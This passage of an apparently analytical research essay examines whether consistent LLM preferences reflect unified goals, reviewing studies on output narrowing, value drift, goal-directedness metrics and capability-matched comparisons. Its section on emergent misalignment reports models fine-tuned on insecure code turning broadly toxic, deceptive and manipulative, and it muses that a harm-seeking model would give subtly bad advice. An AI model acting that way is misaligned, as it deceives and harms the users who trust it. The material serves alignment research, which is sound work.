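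They say that this held in every case, but their figures for individual tasks show exceptions. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353, and it rose substantially on two sets of news articles as well. The summaries also got much worse, and on one of the news sets their win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. The extra variety may therefore consist mostly of bad summaries, but the results do not show that the format never matters.

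### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Diversity, like entropy, can fall either because a model makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated these causes on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If the trained model's correct answers were as diverse as the base model's, the entire loss of diversity came from removing errors. They call any drop in diversity among the correct answers genuine narrowing.

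The split depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys formatting instructions, 83% of the loss was genuine narrowing. On math it was 57% to 64%, and on HumanEval it was under 10%. The HumanEval figure deserves some caution because the base model solved only 1.6% of those problems on a single try, so the researchers had few correct answers to measure for variety.

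This method, like the division of error into bias and variance, needs questions with correct answers, so it does not work for preferences. If a model stops choosing a horse over a kayak, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether it used to misread the question or used to have more varied tastes. The closest substitute would be a set of choices with one clearly mistaken option, such as paying more for the same ticket, to estimate how many of the answers the model stopped giving were mistakes.

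Losing variety can also make errors worse. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the majority of a model's 16 answers scored lower than a single answer because the models had settled on the misconception. These repeated errors count as bias, although they came from popular belief and narrow training, not from an objective.

### Convergence that may start in pretraining

In a second study of Olmo 3, *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give the fine-tuning data a smaller role. They argue that models learn their favorite answers during pretraining and that later stages only reveal and strengthen them.

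They first collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as naming three instrumental songs for a rainy night, from four models: two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another family with published checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses to the same request was already between 0.71 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. After preference optimization and reinforcement learning, it was between 0.81 and 0.84. Almost the same requests produced the most uniform responses at each stage.

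The researchers then edited the training data themselves. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The added examples taught the model only the format of a metaphor. Even so, it soon strongly favored particular metaphors for most topics, usually describing time as a river and often describing doubt as a shadow.

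Next they added one example for each topic. In a version that trained all the model's weights, a single metaphor comparing time to a river raised the share of river metaphors from 57% to 90%. One comparing time to a sandwich lowered it to 39%, but the model never produced a sandwich metaphor. Across their main experiments, the more often the model already used a comparison, the more one extra example strengthened it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

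The conclusion is too strong even for the experiment behind it. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning uses millions of examples, and a teacher's favorite answer may appear in them thousands of times. The result is better evidence that unusual habits need more repetition than familiar ones.

Their experiments on base models provide more direct support. With a plain prompt such as "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. Nobody had fine-tuned these models to be assistants, but a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to make their metaphors converge.

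### What the two studies agree on

Karouzos et al. and Fortier et al. agree that much of the convergence appears by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training that rewards preferred answers, but they explain it differently. Karouzos et al. advise developers to collect training answers from more models, while Fortier et al. doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem directly. Karouzos et al. partly concede this, since they expect broader data to slow the loss of variety but not necessarily to change how much is eventually lost.

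The two accounts fit together better if we think of a base model as having many habits, each suited to a kind of document. Given a plain question about time, it may continue with a poem, a joke or a physics lecture, so its answers vary with the context. An assistant-style opening, or fine-tuning on a few thousand assistant answers, makes the model treat nearly every prompt as the same kind of document. This works like the lopsided test, except that the share *s* now describes which context the model infers. The model may already have had its habit within that context, with fine-tuning only making the context far more common.

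Researchers could test this explanation by giving the Olmo 3 base model an assistant-style opening on all 15 tasks and measuring the diversity of its answers, which neither study did in full. If diversity fell most of the way to Think's level, pretraining would account for most of the convergence. If it stayed near its original level on contested questions, the two teachers would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to choose the prompt carefully, because Fortier and colleagues found that a base model's answers also depend on the examples it sees. When they showed Llama 3.1 three well-worn metaphors, 82% of its metaphors for time were rivers, compared with 27% when they showed it three less conventional ones.

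Both explanations imply that consistent answers need not come from a unified goal. A model can call time a river in 90% of its answers out of strong habit, without a goal behind it. If preferences behave the same way, a model could show a stable ranking of outcomes as soon as it starts answering as an assistant, having learned the ranking from text about assistants and people like them.

### Where a model's stances come from

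Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied values rather than metaphors in *Value Drifts*. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", at many checkpoints during post-training. GPT-4o classified each response as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 responses and agreed with its classification in 92% of them.

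The same base models were trained on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with model-written answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach values. On immigration, the 3-billion-weight Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 with WildChat, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. On the other topics too, WildChat pushed models toward neutrality and Alpaca pushed them toward support.

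The models' stances matched their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and so did the models trained on its conversations.

This is good evidence that narrow data can make a model appear to have a unified value. A model that is neutral on abortion, immigration and climate change would score high on a comparison between situations because it is consistent across very different topics. But its neutrality on all three comes from GPT-3.5's cautious way of answering. The Alpaca model's support across topics may likewise be a habit of agreeing with whatever the question mentions. We could test this by wording the same issue both ways, since a model with this habit would support both more immigration and tighter borders.

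Preference optimization with two popular datasets changed the stances less. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style, and rarely in position. By the KL formula, two stances that earn the same reward keep the same relative odds, so training on such data should do little to shift them. Still, "minimal" slightly understates the drift. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27, compared with the 0.38 that the researchers consider large.

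They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When training rewarded support for immigration, the 3-billion-weight Llama model's support rose by 0.53 with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, and by 0.15 with SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model. It did not rise with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, though PPO moved the model further when the penalty was smaller. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and preference data and end up with models that take quite different stances, and we could not tell from either result whether the model had acquired a goal.

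### When narrow training has broad effects

If narrow training only ever produced local habits, a change that spread to unrelated situations would be strong evidence for a unified goal. Betley and colleagues (2025) found such a change after fine-tuning models on examples in which the assistant answered requests for Python code with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

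The effect also occurs outside software. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and math, using 6,000 generated questions in each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

This resembles the experiment in which developers fine-tune a model only on travel questions and then check how it orders servers. If the model's habits were entirely separate, the damage would have stayed within code. An objective could connect code to general conversation, but so could a character the model has learned. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and online argument has learned what sort of character writes sabotaged code for a trusting user, and how that character talks about everything else. Training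 on the code may make the model more likely to answer as that character. Costa and Vicente, who studied the effect further, call this change a reweighting of the assistant persona.

The control experiments favor the character explanation. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code presented as educational, and broad misalignment did not appear. Someone who writes insecure code for a security class isn't malicious. A local habit of writing bad code would have developed in both cases, since the code was flawed in both, so it doesn't explain the difference.

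*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Features associated with jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active after the fine-tuning, while features tied to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Strengthening single features in models that had not received the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in the misaligned models returned the models close to their original behavior.

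Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. A plausible reason is that the model learns about villains from the stories but learns something about the assistant from the malicious answers.

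### One objective or one character

A character can affect a model's behavior in many situations without having one objective. Sarcasm, deception and manipulation often occur together in stories, so a model can learn them as a bundle, but it is hard to name a single aim that requires all three. A model whose only aim was to harm its users would do better to give polite, subtly bad advice than to be openly toxic, which puts people on their guard. A character therefore explains the open toxicity of these models better than such an aim does, unless the models are not capable enough to hide one.

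Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment, but more strongly on some questions than on others. They could predict the detailed alignment scores after the harmful fine-tuning from the models' internal activity on the test questions before it. This suggests that the strength of the effect on a question depends partly on how the model already represented that question, whereas a single objective should affect any question relevant to it.

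Even the character explanation may be too simple. Costa and Vicente cite a study in which a question's closeness to the training data, measured in the network's internal representations before fine-tuning, predicted whether its answer would become harmful. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different relationship between closeness and harm. This counts against a general switch from one character to another and looks more like spillover between habits that share parts of a network.

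To test how well models stay in character, Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model played 100 people and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less repeatable in all four models. A measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average, which corresponds to roughly four times as much spread between repeated ratings.

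The differences between the assigned characters grew by 70% on average, whereas a unified goal that overrode the characters should have made their answers more alike. A general drift toward extreme ratings could also have widened the differences. MMLU scores did not fall detectably, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain the results.

Decisive answers may not be evidence of strong values, because narrow training can make a model look more opinionated on one questionnaire and leave it almost unchanged on another. Training GPT-4o on secure code, the harmless control, raised its share of extreme moral ratings from 19% to 48%. This increase was more than half as large as the one insecure code produced. Training on secure code also reduced repeatability by 60% on average across the four models. On a personality questionnaire, however, it slightly lowered GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings,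 from 30% to 27%, while insecure code raised it to 60%.

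## Comparing models of matched capability

A matched-capability comparison tries to rule out better knowledge and comprehension as an explanation for rising consistency. Researchers choose models that are equally good at the skills a test requires but differ in size or training, then check whether their consistency still differs. The result depends on how researchers define "equally good", because two reasonable definitions can lead them to choose different pairs of models.

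### Reach and reliability

The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of GSM8K math problems on a single attempt, while Think solved 93%. Karouzos and colleagues also measured pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled answers is correct, and every checkpoint scored between 94% and 97%. The base model and Think can therefore solve nearly the same number of problems, but Think solves them much more reliably.

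If Think had fewer cycles than the base model on a preference test, a researcher who matched models on reach could say that missing knowledge was not the reason. Matching on reliability would have ruled out comparing these two models.

Allowing 16 attempts per problem is a forgiving standard, because a model with a 17% chance of success on each attempt solves the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.83¹⁶, or about 95%. Scores between 94% and 97% therefore do little to distinguish models. The measure is useless on questions with two options, where random guessing gets at least one of 16 answers right 99.998% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure reach on open-ended questions, even if the preference test accepts only "A" or "B".

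The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. On the programming problems in HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

Two equally reliable models can fail in different ways. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on math both answered about 49% correctly. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's score by 15%, but Think's by only 7%. Majority voting corrects scattered mistakes but not repeated ones, so more of Think's errors were probably repeated. In a preference test, two models that are equally good at reading the options could likewise differ in how often they repeat a misreading.

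Preference tests record individual answers, so reliability is closer than reach to what they measure. A model's reliability is also affected by any narrowing from post-training, so matching on it partly controls for both knowledge and narrowing. Matching on reach controls mainly for knowledge. If two models have equal reach and one chooses more consistently, either narrowing or a goal could explain the difference.

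### How training changes reach

A base model and its reinforcement-learning version can often solve nearly the same range of problems, given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such pairs on math, coding and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds.

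The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition math problems that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reliability almost tripled while reach fell slightly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a math competition, another version of the same model solved 19 after training, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without teaching it new ones. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's reach, so they read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on GSM8K. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

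They also tested whether narrower outputs explain why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which meant going from 0.6 to 0.9 on one set of competition problems. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model, so narrowing accounts for only part of the gap. The experiment also shows a limit of matching on entropy in a preference test, because a higher temperature makes all the answers more evenly likely but doesn't restore the original balance between them.

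However, the range of problems a model can solve isn't fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a gap in the GRPO algorithm. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the group average of 0, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach.

Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find these cases. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, then went back to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell by 0.5 percentage points with ordinary reinforcement learning and rose by 9.8 with the new method. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every time, 226 became solvable. That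 would leave 312 unsolved, but 350 were unsolved at the end, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others.

Ordinary training changes reach only slightly on average, but its effect varies widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's reach from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME and lowered Llama 3.1's from 73.6% to 55.4% on another math test. Researchers therefore need to measure the reach of each pair of models they compare. They need to take particular care when one model learned from a stronger teacher, because Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

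### Predicting performance from subtasks

Even models with equal skills may differ in how fully they use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They don't look for equally capable models. Instead, they compare each model with an estimate of its own best performance:

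GD = (achieved − random) / (full use − random).

"Achieved" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the result expected if the model applied all its relevant skills. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its skills.

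The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimeter block, the typical error is 0.8 centimeters after one reading and 0.4 after averaging four.

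To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. A program then ran 10,000 simulations:

1. It took a set of true block heights from one of the model's actual attempts at the tower task.
2. It added to each height an error drawn at random from those the model had made in the separate task.
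3. It picked the two blocks that now looked tallest and recorded their true combined height.
4. It also recorded the combined height of two randomly chosen blocks.

The averages of the last two steps give the "full use" and "random" figures.

Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters. A strong model builds towers of 17 centimeters when its measuring skill predicts 18, and a weak model builds towers of 16 centimeters, as its skill predicts. The strong model scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67, and the weak one scores (16 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 1.0. The strong model builds the taller tower but uses a smaller share of its capability. In a scaling study that recorded only height, the strong model would appear to pursue the goal better.

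Three other tasks follow the same plan. In one, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. The subtasks measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it adds up the heights, and whether it picks the best arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

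The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their skills. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully.

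The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order largely held for how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property of a model. But all the tasks involve stacking blocks, so the agreement may not extend to other kinds of work, and the researchers say a well-established measure would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Performance rose when the prompt encouraged the model to "really go for it" and fell when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, but encouragement came nowhere near closing the gap.

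### Where the subtask method can go wrong

The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on the full task. If a model is just as careless on the subtasks, its predicted performance is too low and its score too high. Suppose the strong model could build towers of 18 centimeters, but it also stops measuring early in the subtask, so its predicted height is only 17.4. Its score rises from 0.67 to 2/2.4 = 0.83, although its towers are the same height.

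There is some evidence that effort varies even within the separate measuring task, which is meant to measure skill. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings a model takes in that task as another indicator of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order as the main scores. The task probably underestimates the skills of the least persistent models most, so the true differences in goal-directedness may be larger than the measured ones.

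The score is also unstable for weak models, because the gap between "full use" and "random" is small. If the prediction for the weak model is off by 0.2 centimeters in either direction, its score can be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.25, while the same error moves the strong model's score only between 0.63 and 0.71. A scaling study would need more data for its smallest models and should report the gap along with the score.

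Poor planning can also look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how to combine the subtasks, although on three of the four tasks the prompt had to remind them that their first idea might not be the best. The study excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses, so it can't show how the score changes with reinforcement learning.

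Even a perfect score would apply only to the goal in the prompt. A model may stop after one measurement because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that balances its current aim against saving energy. A model with a strong unified goal of its own might therefore score low at stacking blocks, and a model with no goal of its own might score 1 because it follows instructions well.

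The prediction step is the useful part of the method for preference consistency. Researchers can ask a model factual questions in the format of the preference test, such as which of two events affects more people, and measure the share it gets right, *p*. The predicted cycle rate for a fixed ranking is then *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a small model answers 80% of the factual questions correctly and a large one 95%. Their predicted cycle rates are 16% and 4.8%. If the observed rates are 22% and 5%, better comprehension accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points between the models, and something else must explain the other 6. This assumes that models misread preference questions as often as factual ones.

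### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, an earlier measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not separate skill from aim. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function, with some noise, than by assuming that it acts at random. The noise is called "maximum entropy" because, for each level of success, the measure uses the most random behavior that would achieve it.

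In the simplest case, a mouse chooses once between a path with cheese and a path without. If it takes the cheese path with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, the best-fitting noisy optimizer also takes it with probability *q*. The score is ln 2 − H(*q*), where H is the entropy of the choice. It is 0 for a mouse that picks at random and about 0.69 for one that always takes the cheese path.

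This makes the measure very sensitive to narrowed outputs. A mouse that takes the cheese path 60% of the time scores 0.02. If sharpening with a power of 10 raises that to 98%, the score rises to 0.61, thirty times as high, even though the mouse still favors the same path. A better sense of smell could have a similar effect. Scores that rise with model size could therefore reflect capability, post-training or a goal.

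Rajcic and Søgaard raise other objections to the measure. In a maze without cheese, no path is better than another, so walking at random is as good as the best strategy. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, since its score there is always 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behavior is equally goal-directed. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it runs. Whether it counts as seeking the hole depends on how the researcher sets up the problem. These cases are artificial, and researchers can handle them by reporting the score only when different actions lead to different results.

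Their objection about granularity is harder to avoid. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a test with one piece can't distinguish these aims. In the block task, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell short of building the tallest tower, but it may have fully pursued a different goal, such as building a tall tower with few measurements. We can't determine which of these goals to score it against by measuring its skills.

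Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle the simpler cases, because an animal that can't move would have very limited predicted performance. They still think any such score measures how well a formal model fits a system. That may be enough for a scaling study if the researchers choose one goal before testing and use it for every model. The score would then show whether larger models fit that goal better, but not whether they have the goal.

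### Measuring beliefs first, then preferences

A model's choices under uncertainty depend on both its probability estimates and its priorities. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient as ill. It may estimate a 60% chance of illness and weigh a missed illness and a false alarm equally, or it may estimate a 30% chance and give a missed illness four times the weight. As models grow, better medical knowledge will change their choices even if their priorities stay the same.

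Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If *p* is the stated probability, the expected costs of the three decisions are

- diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm;
- rule out: *p* × cost of a missed illness;
- defer: cost of deferring.

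With losses of 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed one and 0.5 for deferring, a consistent model diagnoses the disease when its probability, *p*, is above 50%, rules it out when *p* is below 12.5%, and defers in between. A program infers the losses from a model's stated probabilities and decisions. It assumes that the model is more likely to make decisions with lower expected loss, following a logit formula, and finds the losses that best explain the decisions.

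As with the Thurstonian fit, larger costs and less noise have the same effect on the data, so Yamin and colleagues report ratios, such as the cost of a missed illness divided by that of a false alarm. Ratios are useful in scaling studies because if a larger model merely chooses less noisily, all its fitted costs grow by the same factor and the ratios stay the same. A change in the ratios suggests that the model's priorities have changed, provided that the stated probabilities match the ones it uses when it decides.

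The researchers tested four model setups on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each setup, they calculated how often its decisions matched the best decision under its stated probabilities and fitted costs. They repeated the test with a probability added to the prompt, either the one the model had stated in a separate conversation or the true one. They also asked the models to state their costs directly.

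| Model | Original prompt | Own probability added | True probability added | Costs the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 41.2% |

With the original prompt, GPT-5 was less consistent with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. Adding a sentence that repeated GPT-5's own probability estimate raised its consistency with high reasoning by 25 points, making its decisions perfectly consistent without any change to the weights. GPT-5 could already produce that estimate, so the earlier inconsistency did not come from missing medical knowledge. It may not have worked out a probability before deciding, or it may have arrived at a different one.

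The last column shows that the models described their own priorities poorly. The costs they reported explained far fewer decisions than the fitted costs did. This is partly because the researchers fitted the costs to those same decisions, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

A model can also be highly consistent because it makes the same decision in almost every case. With the original prompt, several models deferred nearly every time, and the program inferred that deferring had almost no cost for them. A model that always defers is perfectly consistent with such costs, just as a program that always picks the alphabetically first option has a perfect ranking. Researchers should therefore check that models use all three decisions before comparing their consistency.

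Separating beliefs from preferences didn't fully succeed. Yamin and colleagues used the fitted costs to predict how much the models would improve when given the true probabilities, assuming their costs stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions. Giving the models the probabilities had also changed how they weighed their options, and they now acted as if deferring were more costly. Telling the models which costs to use worked more as intended, with a correlation of 0.56, though some models moved away from the target costs.

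A scaling study could use this method by fitting the ratios for each model size. Unified goals would show up as ratios that agree across domains after adjusting for how serious each disease is, while better medical knowledge should improve the stated probabilities. Because the two were mixed in this study, researchers should fit the ratios under several prompts and trust only the differences between models that appear under all of them.

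### Adjusting for benchmark scores

An easier approach uses existing benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on *Utility Engineering*, tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety actually measure general capability. They collected scores on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They put every benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

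Next they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capabilities score. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this standard, MT-Bench measures capability about as well as the capability benchmarks do.

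The natural next step is to ask how much of the link between size and consistency remains after accounting for capability. Suppose the correlation between size and consistency is 0.80, between size and capability 0.90, and between capability and consistency 0.85. The remaining link, called the partial correlation, is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)] ≈ 0.15.

Nearly all of the relationship disappears, but the estimate is very uncertain when size and capability are so closely linked. The main comparison in *Utility Engineering* uses 23 models. With that many, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.54, which is compatible with either no remaining effect or a substantial one.

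Errors in the capabilities score bias the comparison in the other direction. If exam questions only roughly measure the skills needed for preference tests, adjusting for exam scores removes only part of the effect of those skills, and the rest looks like an independent effect of model size. Ren and colleagues' score covers grade-school math, medical exams and common-sense questions, but it does not test whether a model can compare very different outcomes, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

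Agreement between models needs a similar adjustment. Two accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a metric called CAPA for comparing models and examines how their similarity changes with capability. A simple version of such an adjustment works as follows. If two models are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 82%. Now suppose the weaker pair actually match on 68% of questions and the stronger pair on 88%. The share of the possible excess over chance is

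(0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 and (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

The raw agreement rises by 20 points, but the adjusted agreement doesn't change at all.

Preferences have no correct answers, but researchers could use the majority choice in a survey of people instead. They would calculate how often each model matches the majority, and from that how often two models would agree if they had nothing else in common. The convergence of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues reported would be more interesting if the models agreed more often than this, because models that merely learn the same human ranking should agree only this often. Shared errors in the training data could still make them agree more often.

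### When matching removes the effect

If unified goals make models more capable, matching models on capability can hide those goals. A model that pursues one aim throughout a long task may take extra measurements, detect when it has drifted, and finish more often. Its benchmark scores would then rise because its goals had unified, and adjusting for those scores would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for, a mistake statisticians call over-adjustment.

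A simplified example shows that the loss can be complete. Suppose a model's benchmark score and its consistency both equal the sum of its knowledge and its degree of goal unification, each measured on an arbitrary scale.

| Model | Knowledge | Unification | Benchmark score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Models A and B have the same benchmark scores, but B has much more unified goals and reaches those scores with less knowledge. A researcher who matches on benchmark scores will compare the two, find that they are equally consistent, and wrongly conclude that only capability matters. Comparing B with C, which has as much knowledge as B, correctly shows the effect of unification. But choosing that pair requires a measure of knowledge that doesn't also measure unification.

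Short, narrow tests come closest to measuring capability apart from motivation. A unified goal can do little to improve a model's answer to a single question about what an outcome means or which of two numbers is larger, but it could greatly affect the model's score on a long software project. Researchers should therefore match models on the comprehension and comparison skills that the preference test requires and leave out broad capability indexes, especially those that include long tasks. The subtasks in the block experiments follow the same principle, although effort on them varied, which shows that motivation can affect even a short test.

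A second design changes a model's capability while keeping its weights, and so any goals, fixed. Researchers can help a small model with explanations and majority voting, measure how much its consistency depends on comprehension alone, and subtract only that amount from the difference in consistency between small and large models.

The small model answers 80% of factual questions correctly and has a cycle rate of 22%. Suppose explanations and majority voting raise its accuracy to 90% and lower its cycle rate to 16%, a drop of 0.6 points for each point of accuracy. At that rate, the large model's accuracy of 95% predicts a cycle rate of 13%, but its actual rate is 5%. Better comprehension then accounts for 9 of the 17 points between the two models, and the other 8 could come from unification, narrowed outputs or narrow data. A regression across many models of different sizes might attribute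 all 17 points to capability, because capability and unification would rise together.

The straight line from 80% to 95% accuracy is a guess, so researchers should test several levels of help, as well as versions of the questions that are harder for the large model to read. They also need to check that the help doesn't change what the model prefers, as the added probabilities did in the medical study. For example, explanations that mention how many people an outcome affects may steer a model toward the larger number. If the help only reduces misreading, most of the model's majority choices should stay the same, and those that change should mostly be ones where the model was nearly evenly split.

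## Control models and baseline choosers

Matched comparisons use existing models. Researchers can also build a chooser that is affected by one confound but lacks the kind of goal they are looking for, then give it the same preference test. If it scores as high as a trained model, the trained model's score is not evidence of a goal. Economists have used imaginary choosers in a similar way since the 1960s.

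### Shoppers who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker asked what demand would look like if households chose at random among the combinations of goods that used up their budgets. If each shopper splits $12 at random between bread and cheese, they spend $6 on cheese on average, which buys three pieces at $2 each or two at $3. Demand falls as the price rises, as it would with careful shoppers, but here it falls only because the budget is limited.

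Stephen Bronars applied the idea to consistency tests in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). The power of a test is its chance of catching a chooser who lacks the property in question. Bronars simulated random shoppers who faced the same prices and budgets as real consumers, and counted how often a shopper's purchases contradicted each other. If random shoppers usually pass the test, a pass by real consumers is little evidence that they choose consistently.

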